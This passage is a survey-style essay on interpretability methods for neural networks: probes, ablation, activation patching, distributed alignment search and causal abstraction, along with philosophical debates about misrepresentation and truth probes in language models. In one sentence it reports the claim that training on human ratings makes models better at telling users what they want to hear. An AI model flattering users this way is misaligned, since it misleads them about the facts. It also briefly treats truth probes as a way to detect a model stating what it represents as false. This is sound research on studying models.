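The remaining possibility is that the layer only repeats what its input already made obvious. Researchers often train one probe on the layer and another on a baseline, such as the word's initial vector, and subtract the baseline's score from the layer's. Hewitt and colleagues object that this can hide what a layer contributes. For example, a layer might encode part of speech only for words like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Such words are fairly rare, so the layer would score worse than the baseline even though it adds information the baseline lacks. In *conditional probing*, one probe receives both the baseline and the layer, another receives the baseline alone, and the difference between their scores measures what the layer adds.

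For coarse part-of-speech tags in ELMo, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of usable information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between the layers was therefore information that the word alone already supplied.

Pimentel and colleagues made a related comparison in eleven languages and found that BERT's vectors yielded more information about part of speech than a baseline that ignored context in only five of them. The models in these experiments are obsolete, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The experiments still show that a probe can tag words very accurately without revealing much about how a network handles context.

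### How powerful a probe may be

Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex it is. This is right if the goal is to estimate mutual information, because a better probe gives a tighter lower bound. They add that, by this measure, there is no difference between a layer encoding a feature and a probe learning to compute it. But their theorem implies that the layer holds exactly as much information about the feature as the sentence does, which makes the estimate rather pointless. They acknowledge that researchers need a formal definition of how easy a feature is to extract. Hewitt and colleagues go further and conclude that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information at all.

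The language model trained on Othello moves illustrates the risk of using a powerful probe. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes had an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the possibility that the activations reveal only the list of moves, and that a powerful probe, having learned the rules, could compute the board from those moves. In that case, the probe could predict the board even though the model did not represent it.

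Conversely, a weak probe can miss features that a representation carries. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a single unit stores two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), as $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive value means the first feature is present, and a negative value means the second is. A probe that can replace negative numbers with zero recovers both features, except when both are present and cancel out. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, this probe reaches an $R^2$ (the share of a feature's variance that the probe accounts for) of about 0.99. The best linear probe reaches only 0.5, however rare the features are. A network's next layer could easily replace negative numbers with zero, so a poor score from a linear probe would not show that the features were unavailable to the network.

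Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing between strong and weak probes. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose counting the bits needed to transmit the labels together with those needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises a long table takes more bits to describe, which raises the total. But Hewitt and colleagues note that the researcher must still choose which family of probes to consider. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two sides differ less than they seem to, and shows that Hewitt and Liang's selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' comparison with a baseline have very similar errors when both are measured in cross-entropy.

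Ivanova and colleagues argue that the right probe depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants only to predict a disorder from brain data can use any method that works. Someone looking for simple structure, such as syntax trees reflected in distances between vectors, should use a simple probe, because the probe's form is the hypothesis being tested. To find out whether later layers could use a feature, a researcher needs a probe that resembles those layers. Most steps between layers in a language model are nonlinear, so a linear probe is only a rough substitute.

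Harding likewise treats probes as proxies for how the rest of the network might decode a feature. Harding proposes a linear probe no larger than necessary as the default, but allows evidence about a particular model to overrule it. What the rest of the network can decode is the most relevant standard for deciding whether a feature is available to the network. A researcher may overestimate what is available if the probe is more powerful than the later layers, and underestimate it if the probe is weaker.

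### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, according to the evidence they need:

| Level | What the claim says |
|---|---|
| L1: representation | Some reader predicts the feature better than a stated predictor without access to the layer. |
| L2: accessibility | A reader from a stated class recovers the feature's value to within a stated tolerance. |
| L3: identification | A method recovers the directions that encode the features, apart from their order, sign and scale. |
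| L4: functional substitution | Replacing the activation vector with a reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour. |
| L5: causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. |
| L6: mechanistic faithfulness | An explanation in terms of features predicts the effects of changes that nobody used to fit it. |

The word "representation" has a much weaker sense at L1 than in the philosophical accounts, because L1 requires only a statistical link. Shi and colleagues place successful linear probes at L1 or L2, depending on how accurately they recover the feature. The probe that was wrong about 10% of pictures reaches L1 because it does better than guessing, but its $R^2$ is at most 0.64, so it misses L2 if the researcher requires 0.9. In the example of two features stored in one unit, the linear reader reaches L1 for both features, while the nonlinear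 reader also reaches L2 if the features are rare enough.

Random labels, untrained networks and conditional probing can make a claim at L1 or L2 more credible, but they cannot raise it to L5, because none of them involves an intervention.

A representation can meet a higher level without meeting all the levels below it. For example, a later layer may use a feature without recovering its value to the tolerance that L2 requires, so a failed probe does not prove that the feature has no effect on the network's output. A reader may also recover the values of features accurately even when the data do not determine the directions that encode them, which gives L2 without L3.

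## Using the information

A network might have two hidden units, $a$ and $b$, that are both 1 when a picture is red and 0 when it is blue. Only $a$ has an outgoing connection, and the network outputs "red" if $a$ is above 0.5 and "blue" otherwise. A probe can read the colour perfectly from either unit, but the network uses only the information in $a$. A researcher can show this by running the network on a red picture and setting one unit to 0, its value for a blue picture. Changing $a$ turns the output to "blue", but changing $b$ has no effect.

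Millière and Buckner compare unused information to the ripples from block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word they spelled. To find out what information a network uses, Millière and Buckner turn to the interventionist account of causation, which says that one variable directly causes another if some possible change to the first would change the second, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed.

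The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on the hypothesis often confuses two claims. The claim about *formation*, the step from the input to the internal state, is true if a linear probe can predict the feature from that state with an average error below a stated limit. The claim about *use*, the step from the state to the output, is true if changing the feature in the state changes the output in the corresponding way. Units $a$ and $b$ both meet the standard for formation, but only $a$ meets the standard for use.

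Lee and colleagues add that either claim can be tested only for a particular model, location, feature and set of inputs. In the model trained on Othello moves, for example, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Lee and colleagues also define "use" only for features that a linear probe can recover. This seems too narrow, because later layers may be able to read a feature that a linear probe misses.

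### Removing a feature

Harding tests the use condition by removing only a layer's information about a feature and checking whether the output gets worse. Researchers call the removal of all or part of a state *ablation*.

Probes again stand in for the later layers. An intervention removes the feature if it makes every successful and plausible probe for that feature less certain. It preserves the other features if their probes give nearly the same predictions as before.

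In the invented two-unit layer from earlier sections, the direction (1, −1) separates the colours and (1, 1) separates the shapes. A researcher can remove colour by subtracting each vector's component along (1, −1). The red square's vector (3, 1) and the blue square's (1, 3) both become (2, 2), and both circles become (5, 5). No probe can then distinguish red from blue, but the dot product with (1, 1) is still 4 for squares and 10 for circles. Setting the first unit to zero would be a worse test because it would reduce the dot products to 1 and 3 for the squares and to 4 and 6 for the circles, so a later unit with a cut-off at 7 would classify every picture as a square.

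Harding also requires the output to get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural changes these to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it may do worse at the task, but it still gets the grammatical number right. The intervention should also have no effect on inputs for which grammatical number is irrelevant. If it changes the output for those inputs, it has probably disturbed something else.

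Researchers cannot check every plausible probe or every other feature. Harding suggests training several probes, controlling for the features that matter to competing explanations, and keeping the change to the activation vector as small as possible. Researchers can also compare the effect of this change with that of random changes of the same size.

An ablation that leaves the network's answer unchanged is weaker evidence than one that changes it, because the network may have a backup. Suppose both $a$ and $b$ had outgoing weights of 1, and the network answered "red" whenever their sum was above 0.5. Setting either unit to 0 for a red picture would leave the sum at 1 and the answer unchanged. A researcher who ablated only one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that the network used neither.

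### Swapping a feature

Ablation can show that a network needs some information, but replacing one value with another allows a more specific prediction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the standard method, *activation patching*, with an example about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
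2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. This operation is also called an *interchange intervention*. The *source* is the input that supplies the state, and the *base* is the input used in the patched run.

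A researcher can also swap only what lies along one direction. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, the patched state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

In the invented layer, let the red square, (3, 1), be the base and the blue circle, (4, 6), be the source. Replacing the base's component along (1, −1), scaled to length 1, with the source's component gives (1, 3), the vector for a blue square. This changes the colour to the source's and keeps the base's shape. If the network uses this direction for colour, it should output "blue square".

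### Comparing a network with an algorithm

That prediction assumes that the network finds the colour, finds the shape and combines them. *Interchange intervention accuracy* measures how well such a hypothesis predicts the effects of swaps. It is the share of base and source pairs for which the patched network gives the output that the stated algorithm predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[N(b_i, s_i) = A(b_i, s_i)\big].$$

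Here $N(b_i, s_i)$ is the network's output on base $b_i$ with part of its state taken from source $s_i$. $A(b_i, s_i)$ is the algorithm's output on the same base when the matching variable takes its value from the source. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

A score needs a baseline, and here a patch that did nothing would score 50%. The four pictures give 16 ways to choose a base and a source. In 8 of these, the two have the same colour, so the algorithm predicts no change.

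Researchers use this score to test whether an algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines this as having a map from the network's states to the algorithm's states under which interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network. Experiments test only a sample of interventions, usually with values that real inputs produce, so a high score supports the claim but doesn't prove it.

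Causal abstraction requires more than matching outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that gives the same outputs as a model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's. A task that Sutter and colleagues used shows how two algorithms can give the same outputs through different intermediate steps. The network receives two pairs of items and must answer "true" if the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. One algorithm first works out whether the first two items are equal. Another copies the first item and does the rest in one step. Both give the same answer on every ordinary input.

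A swap can distinguish the two algorithms. Suppose the base input is A, A, B, B, for which the answer is "true", and the source input is C, C, D, E. In the first algorithm, the swap copies over the fact that the source's first pair is equal. The base's first pair is also equal, so the answer stays "true". In the second, the swap replaces the base's first item with C, which doesn't match the A beside it, so the answer becomes "false".

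### Learning which direction to swap

Researchers rarely know in advance which direction to swap. *Distributed alignment search*, a method developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, learns it from the effects of swaps:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer and the number of dimensions that the variable may occupy.
2. Start with a rotation of the layer's activation space. This expresses each activation vector in new coordinates without losing information.
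3. For many base and source pairs, swap the chosen number of coordinates, rotate back and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust the rotation, but not the network's weights, to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction.
5. Measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs not used in training.

Lee and colleagues write the swap as

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{\top}\big[(I - \Pi)Rh_{\text{base}} + \Pi R h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

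where $R$ is the rotation and $\Pi$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. $I$ leaves a vector unchanged, and $R^{\top}$ reverses the rotation. In the invented layer, the search could succeed with a rotation of 45 degrees, which turns (1, −1) into one of the new axes.

Makelov and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 Small, which can complete sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence. Heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. Makelov and colleagues searched the residual stream between these two groups of heads for one direction that carried the signal. They then replaced the value along this direction with the value from a prompt with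 the two names in the opposite order. If the model uses this direction, it should now rank "John" above "Mary".

They measured how far the patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where a 100% reduction removes the preference and a larger one reverses it. Patching the direction they found reduced the preference by 140.7% on average and changed the model's answer to the wrong name in 74.8% of cases, compared with 54.8% when they replaced the whole residual stream vector at that point. The higher figure needs independent support because the search selected the direction for its effect on the output. Some support comes from a second direction, which they calculated from what most shifts the later heads' attention between the two names. Patching it reduced the preference by 111.5%.

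### Encoded but unused

An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units, but it adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream. The layer's output matrix therefore maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero. A probe trained on the hidden units can read a feature from those dimensions, but changing the feature there cannot affect what the model does. Like unit $b$, such a feature would have a vehicle with no outgoing connection.

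Makelov and colleagues found evidence of this in layer 8. One direction in the ignored dimensions distinguished prompts by the order of the names, but patching along it alone had no effect on the output. The experiment on the residual stream showed that the model uses the order of the names, but it does not use the copy in this direction.

The same possibility makes it harder to interpret the cases Joshi and colleagues cite, in which accurate probes found directions that did not reliably control behaviour. The model may not use the feature, or the probe may have found a different vehicle for it from the one the model uses. For example, a probe trained on $a$ and $b$ could put all its weight on $b$ and predict colour perfectly. Pushing the activations along that probe's direction would then not change the network's answer, even though the answer depends entirely on colour.

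### Effects through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that has three hidden units and always outputs its input, $x$. The first unit copies $x$ but has no outgoing connection. The second is always 0 but has an outgoing weight of 2. The third copies $x$ and has an outgoing weight of 1. The network's hidden state is therefore (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5.

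Patching the third unit from the second input into the first gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, the correct value. Patching only the first unit has no effect because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching only the second has no effect because it is 0 for both inputs. But patching along (1, 1, 0), the direction that combines the first two units equally, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again correct, at 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch carries part of the difference in the first unit into the second, which changes the output. It produces the correct value even though the network never normally sends $x$ through the second unit.

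Distributed alignment search can find such directions in real models. It found one in the hidden units of GPT-2 Small's layer 8 MLP, and replacing the activations along that direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7%. But replacing all the hidden activations in that layer increased the preference by 8%. If the layer normally carried the signal, replacing all of them should have weakened the preference too.

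Researchers can test for dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that does not affect the next step and patched along what remained. The reduction in the preference fell from 46.7% to 13.5%, so most of the effect had depended on a difference that the model cannot normally use. When they split the residual-stream direction in a similar way, the part connected to later steps still reduced the preference by 127.5%, which is good evidence that the model uses that direction.

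Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely that the layer 8 MLP contains two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel each other's effects, with the patch changing only one of them. The same explanation would require such a pair in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature. They admit that the distinction between suspicious and genuine directions is artificial in their three-unit network, since rotating its hidden layer gives the suspicious direction the role of the genuine one. In the real model, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

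Dormant pathways also matter for model editing. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple kind of edit to the model's weights. Researchers had been puzzled that such edits to layers that did not seem to store a fact could still change it. If the edits open dormant pathways, that would explain the result.

### States the network never has

A broader objection is that the experiment tests the network in a state, (3, 2, 1), that it never enters on its own, since the second unit is always 0 in normal operation. Ablation often has the same problem. Removing colour from the invented layer gives (2, 2) and (5, 5), neither of which is the vector for any of the four pictures. If later layers respond erratically to unfamiliar states, a change in the output may reveal little about how they normally work.

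Swapping values between real inputs reduces this risk. In the invented layer, the swap gave exactly the vector for a blue square. But a combination of values can be new even if each value occurs in real inputs. In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, for example, patching in values from real prompts still pushed the MLP's output outside its usual range along the direction that the later heads respond to.

Ruling out every unfamiliar state would be too strict. If all the red shapes in a collection are squares, a researcher can separate colour from shape only by creating a combination the network has not processed before. It is more reasonable to require researchers to compare the patched states with ordinary ones, especially along directions that later components read, and to check whether the effect remains when the change is smaller. An effect that appears only far outside the normal range is weak evidence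 that the network uses the information.

### Maps that are too powerful

Distributed alignment search only rotates a layer before making the swap. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, at least for swaps of values that real inputs produce. The assumptions are:

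- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second assumption is close to the injectivity theorem for language models. It means each state identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can recode the state as whatever variables the algorithm uses. After a swap, the map can convert the result into a state that makes the network give the predicted answer. The researcher then attributes to the network computation that the map performs.

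Unlike the theorem, the experiments included networks that could not perform the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, on a version of the task with two names. With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights. On the task with four items, the most complex maps scored over 80% on an untrained network. However, the algorithm that copies the first item stayed near 50% with every kind of map Sutter and colleagues tried, even though the theorem allows a perfect alignment. They suspect that their nonlinear map was not powerful enough.

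Restricting the map to rotations restores much of the contrast between trained and untrained models. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the score for linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. With the most powerful nonlinear map, the score was nearly perfect throughout, even before training. Another reason to prefer linear maps is that units compute weighted sums, so the next layer can respond directly to a change along a direction, whereas a complicated map may perform a computation that no part of the network performs.

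A search restricted to linear maps could miss features that a network uses, because some networks encode features nonlinearly. Lee and colleagues cite recurrent networks (which process a sequence one step at a time) that store a token's position in concentric layers rather than along a direction. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the map may be, and compare the problem to the unresolved debate about how powerful a probe may be. Harding's approach to probes suggests at least a partial answer, which is that the map should be no more powerful than what the later layers could plausibly do with the state. A researcher can investigate separately what those layers could do.

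Tests on new inputs also help, but they have to be hard. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues call such a map an extreme form of overfitting and note that it may be impossible to learn from limited data, or may fail on inputs outside the training set. But the perfect scores for random models were on held-out test pairs, so testing on new pairs of the same kind is not enough. A harder test would fit the map on some names and sentence patterns and try it on others. Researchers should also repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network, as they do with probes.

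## Misrepresentation and the choice between candidate features

If a state stands for whatever regularly switches it on, any regular error can be explained away by adding its cause to the list of things the state stands for. Suppose a unit in a picture-sorting network switches on for red squares, and also for orange squares in dim light. We would naturally say that the unit stands for red and misrepresents the dim orange squares. On this view, however, it stands for "red, or orange in dim light", and represents both kinds of square correctly. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because of the "or".

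Theories based on information alone have trouble explaining misrepresentation. On Dretske's definition, no signal can carry the information that a blue picture is red. A unit that switches on for 90% of red pictures and 10% of blue ones meets the weaker definition, but these percentages only describe how often the unit switches on and do not make its response to a blue picture a mistake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that philosophers give misrepresentation so much attention because the distinction between correct and incorrect representation is arguably central. Teleological theories explain content through biological function, and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts their treatment of error as an advantage over rival theories. A state with the function of indicating red can occur when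 nothing red is there, just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood.

### Correcting a state to see whether it was wrong

Harding makes the possibility of misrepresentation one of the conditions because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. A layer misrepresents an input's part of speech, for example, when it carries information about part of speech but later layers process that input as though it were a different part of speech. If the layer carries no such information, it does not represent part of speech at all.

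Harding's test is to correct the state and see whether the output improves. Recall the model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher changes the activation vector from $h$ to $h_{\text{new}}$ so that, for every successful and plausible probe $g$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, g(h_{\text{new}})) < D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, g(h)).$$

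Here $p$ is the true distribution over parts of speech, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far a probe's prediction is from it. Since "waltzes" is certainly a noun in this sentence, the divergence is $-\log_2$ of the probability the probe gives to "noun". If the change raises this probability from 20% to 90%, the divergence falls from about 2.3 bits to 0.15. Probes for other features should give nearly the same predictions as before. If the model now gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the original vector misrepresented the word.

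The improvement could have another cause, such as a change that makes the model accept almost any sentence. A useful control would be "John waltzes across the room", where "waltzes" really is a verb. Pushing the vector towards "noun" should make the model less likely to accept this sentence.

If a network makes no errors for a researcher to correct, the researcher can produce one by intervention, which is enough because Harding requires only that errors be possible. For example, if a researcher replaces the colour value in a run on a red square with the value from a blue circle, and the network answers "blue square", it has treated a red picture as blue. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call a separate misrepresentation criterion redundant for representations of truth because testing for use already includes switching a state from "true" to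 "false". The same reasoning applies to any feature that passes a swap test, but not to ablation, which removes a value without putting a wrong one in its place.

### The map of Toronto

Yetman leaves misrepresentation out. On this account, an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

- *Information*: the state carries information about the feature.
- *Exploitability*: the system's behaviour can depend on the state in a way that fits what the state is about.
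- *Behaviour*: exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that would survive small changes in the circumstances.
- *Role*: the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman claims that the four conditions are jointly sufficient, and leaves open whether each is necessary.

The main objection to Harding's criterion is that whether a representation is correct does not by itself explain success or failure. Someone who uses an accurate map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, and a map that is wrong about everything except the highways will serve a driver who stays on them.

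These examples count against any theory that equates correct representation with success. They are weaker against Harding, who holds that misrepresentation usually, but not always, makes performance worse. The highway map misrepresents harmlessly, so it cannot show that something can be a representation without being capable of error. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that cannot be wrong, because nobody can know something false. But a belief that amounts to knowledge is still the kind of state that can be false, which is all Harding's criterion requires.

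Yetman also objects that Harding ties each representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but it helps equally to explain trips between any other two points in the city. This is a good reason to prefer claims that hold across tasks. But the evidence still comes from particular tasks, and Yetman accepts that how robust a behaviour is depends on the task and the environment. A researcher who has tested one task can claim that a network represents a feature for that task, but has to test other tasks before making a broader claim.

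Leaving misrepresentation out of an account of representation causes more trouble when features occur together. If all the red shapes in a collection are squares, a state that carries information about redness also carries information about squareness, and behaviour that depends on the state is related to both. Yetman's conditions could then hold for both features, unless "robust" behaviour has to extend to pictures such as red circles. Yetman acknowledges that the account does not explain what determines a state's content. To choose between "red" and "square" as the content, someone has to decide which pictures the state would misrepresent.

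### The frog and the fly

The standard example of this problem is a frog that snaps its tongue at small dark moving things. Around the frog's pond, most of these are flies, and flies are food. The brain state that triggers the snap could therefore represent a small dark moving thing, a fly, or food. Suppose someone shoots a pellet past the frog, and the frog snaps at it. The state is correct if it represents a small dark moving thing, but wrong if it represents food.

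In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga calls this *indeterminacy* one of the most prominent objections to naturalistic theories of content. He argues that existing accounts cannot solve it and proposes a new account.

Neuroscientists face a practical version of the problem. In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) considers V1, the first visual area of the cortex, which responds strongly to a photograph of a landscape on a computer screen. This response alone doesn't show whether V1 detects landscapes, images on screens, or simple features such as edges. The classic solution is to break the stimulus into parts and present them separately, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with lines of different widths and orientations.

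Sometimes it is hard to tell which of two features a brain region responds to. A region in the temporal lobe responds more to faces than to other objects, but people are also experts at recognising faces, so the region might respond to expertise. Gauthier and colleagues (1999) tested this with car experts and bird-watchers, and found that the region became active when participants looked at objects from their own field.

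Researchers can also put both features into one statistical model of a neuron's activity, which estimates how much each explains beyond what the other does. Poldrack warns that the real cause may be a correlated feature left out of the model. The method also fails if the two features always occur together in the data, because neither explains anything the other doesn't.

### Probes for truth

A probe that detects whether a language model represents a statement as true might reveal when the model outputs something it represents as false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on models' activations to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were highly accurate on their datasets, which included sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but not negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

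In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested such probes on negated sentences. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. It fell even when they also trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had learned to detect something that correlated with truth only in the original kind of sentence.

The probes may have detected whether the words in a sentence belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do, and ignored "not", but this cannot fully explain their scores on negated sentences. A probe that did only this and scored 80% on the original sentences would score 20% on their negations, and the actual scores were closer to guessing.

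The result also does not show that the model, an early version of LLaMA, lacked a representation of truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between affirmative and negative statements. One of their hypotheses was that models represent the truth of different types of statement without a single feature for truth. If so, a probe trained on one type could fail on another even though the model represents the truth of both. These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and newer models may differ.

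Yetman replies that the probes relied on a shortcut, as networks themselves sometimes do. McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that BERT relied partly on shared words when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Yetman argues that a successful probe still shows that a state carries information about truth, even if only through something correlated with truth. Similarly, cells in V1 respond most directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain processes their signals as information about objects.

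This is a fair defence of the information condition for the kind of sentence where the probe succeeded, but it does not help to decide whether the state represents truth or the thing correlated with truth. The comparison with V1 depends on what the rest of the brain does with V1's signals, so a researcher would need similar evidence about the model's later layers. For example, if the state represents only whether the words belong together, later layers would have to reverse its effect when the sentence contains "not".

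### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for treating a state as belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the values that a probe reads from the state are mostly right on claims that the model should get right.
- *Coherence*: the values for different sentences fit together logically, and rewording a sentence does not change its value.
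- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state works across subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

Accuracy alone cannot show that a network represents truth rather than a related feature. Researchers can only measure accuracy on claims whose answers they know, which rules out claims about free will or the future economy. Among the claims they can use, the true ones are usually also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists.

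Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. More generally, for any statements $A$ and $B$,

$$P(\text{not } A) = 1 - P(A), \qquad P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A).$$

A probe that reads 0.9 for "Paris is in France" and 0.8 for "Paris is not in France" violates the first rule.

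Coherence concerns relations between represented contents, so no single state can be coherent on its own. The relation between the values for $A$ and "not $A$" has to reflect the relation between the two statements. This makes coherence a kind of structural correspondence, with logical relations in place of distances on a map. But the two values can come from separate runs, so a coherent model need not represent that one statement negates the other.

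Coherence is also too weak on its own. The statements that are true in a world where Paris is the capital of Italy are coherent, so a probe could meet this standard by tracking what is true in that world rather than in ours. An accuracy requirement would rule out such a probe. Burns and colleagues (2022) used a version of coherence to train probes without labels for which statements were true, and Herrmann and Levinstein found that these probes were fragile too.

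Uniformity has a more practical purpose. If a model tracked truth in a different way for every subject, Herrmann and Levinstein would still say it had beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not read its beliefs about a new subject. The difference between affirmative and negative statements is weak evidence against uniformity, at least if uniformity requires a single direction for truth.

Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar. Changing a noun from plural to singular should turn "are" into "is", but a belief has no such fixed effect, because what someone does with it depends on their goals. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest tests in which the goal is clear. For example, suppose a prompt asks for the cheaper of two record players, priced at \$50 and \$75. Pushing the model's internal state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false"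 should make it more likely to choose the \$75 one.

### What counts as success

Shea uses an animal's history to decide what counts as an error. Natural selection can preserve a behaviour, feedback can reinforce it, and it can persist because it helps the animal to survive. An outcome is a success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish or maintain the behaviour. As Williams explains, frogs go on snapping at small dark moving things because these have usually been flies, or food, so catching a pellet is a failure. This rules out "small dark moving thing" as the description of the frog's task, but it does not decide between "fly" and "food".

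Williams takes a language model's relevant history to be its training. In *pre-training*, the model predicts the next token of an existing text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights according to how far the prediction was from the actual token. A false statement counts as a good prediction if the text contains it. Many models then undergo *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People say which of two responses they prefer, often judging by criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. A second network learns to predict these preferences, and its ratings guide further training of the language model.

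Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people had heard about it. A model that hadn't been retrained would still name Warsaw as the capital. This answer would be a success if the model had only been pre-trained, because "Warsaw" would still be the most likely continuation, but a failure if the model had also been trained on people's ratings of whether its answers were true.

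Human ratings do not remove the indeterminacy, however. If most raters believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, they would reward "Sydney". Truth and the raters' approval go together during training, much as food and small dark moving things do around the pond. Williams argues that answers earn good ratings because of what they mean. This is plausible where the raters know the facts, but where they don't, training rewards what the raters believe or like. Herrmann and Levinstein say this kind of training makes models better at telling users what they want to hear.

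A standard can also come from design rather than training. A review of Shea's book, *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea*, notes that intentional design can take the place of a history of reinforcement. An engineer who builds a geography quiz from a model that has only been pre-trained intends it to give true answers, so "Warsaw" would fail by the standard of design even if it succeeded by the standard of training. Harding avoids the dispute by letting the researcher stipulate the task. That is enough to test an explanation of how the model performs the task, but it leaves open whether the model's states are about anything apart from the researcher's interests.

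### Colours or colour words

A text-only model has no contact with coloured objects. Bender and Koller (2020) compared such a model to a clever octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands. They argued that the octopus could learn which signals tend to follow which, and even send plausible replies, but could not connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts.

Williams argues that a language model's being limited to text does not settle which features its states represent. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that the structure of language models' states for colour words modestly matches the similarities between the colours. But the way people use colour words may have a similar structure. If the model relies only on the statistics of these words, its correspondence with the colours is a side effect.

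How a model was trained affects which explanation is more plausible, but does not establish which is correct. A model that has only been pre-trained might still use facts about the world to predict text. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the true capital and adjust its answer towards a likely mistake. A model trained on human ratings, meanwhile, could give many true answers using word statistics. Williams thinks there is more reason to expect states that correspond to the world in models trained on ratings, because their task includes respecting the facts. Showing that either kind of model represents colours requires evidence about which correspondence it uses.

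### Pulling the candidates apart

Getting this evidence requires inputs on which the candidate features differ. For truth, negated sentences are one example. For capitals, Williams suggests countries such as Australia and Nigeria, whose names probably occur more often with "Sydney" and "Lagos" than with their capitals. For colours, "black" and "white" would be a good pair, since the colours look very different but people often use the words in similar contexts.

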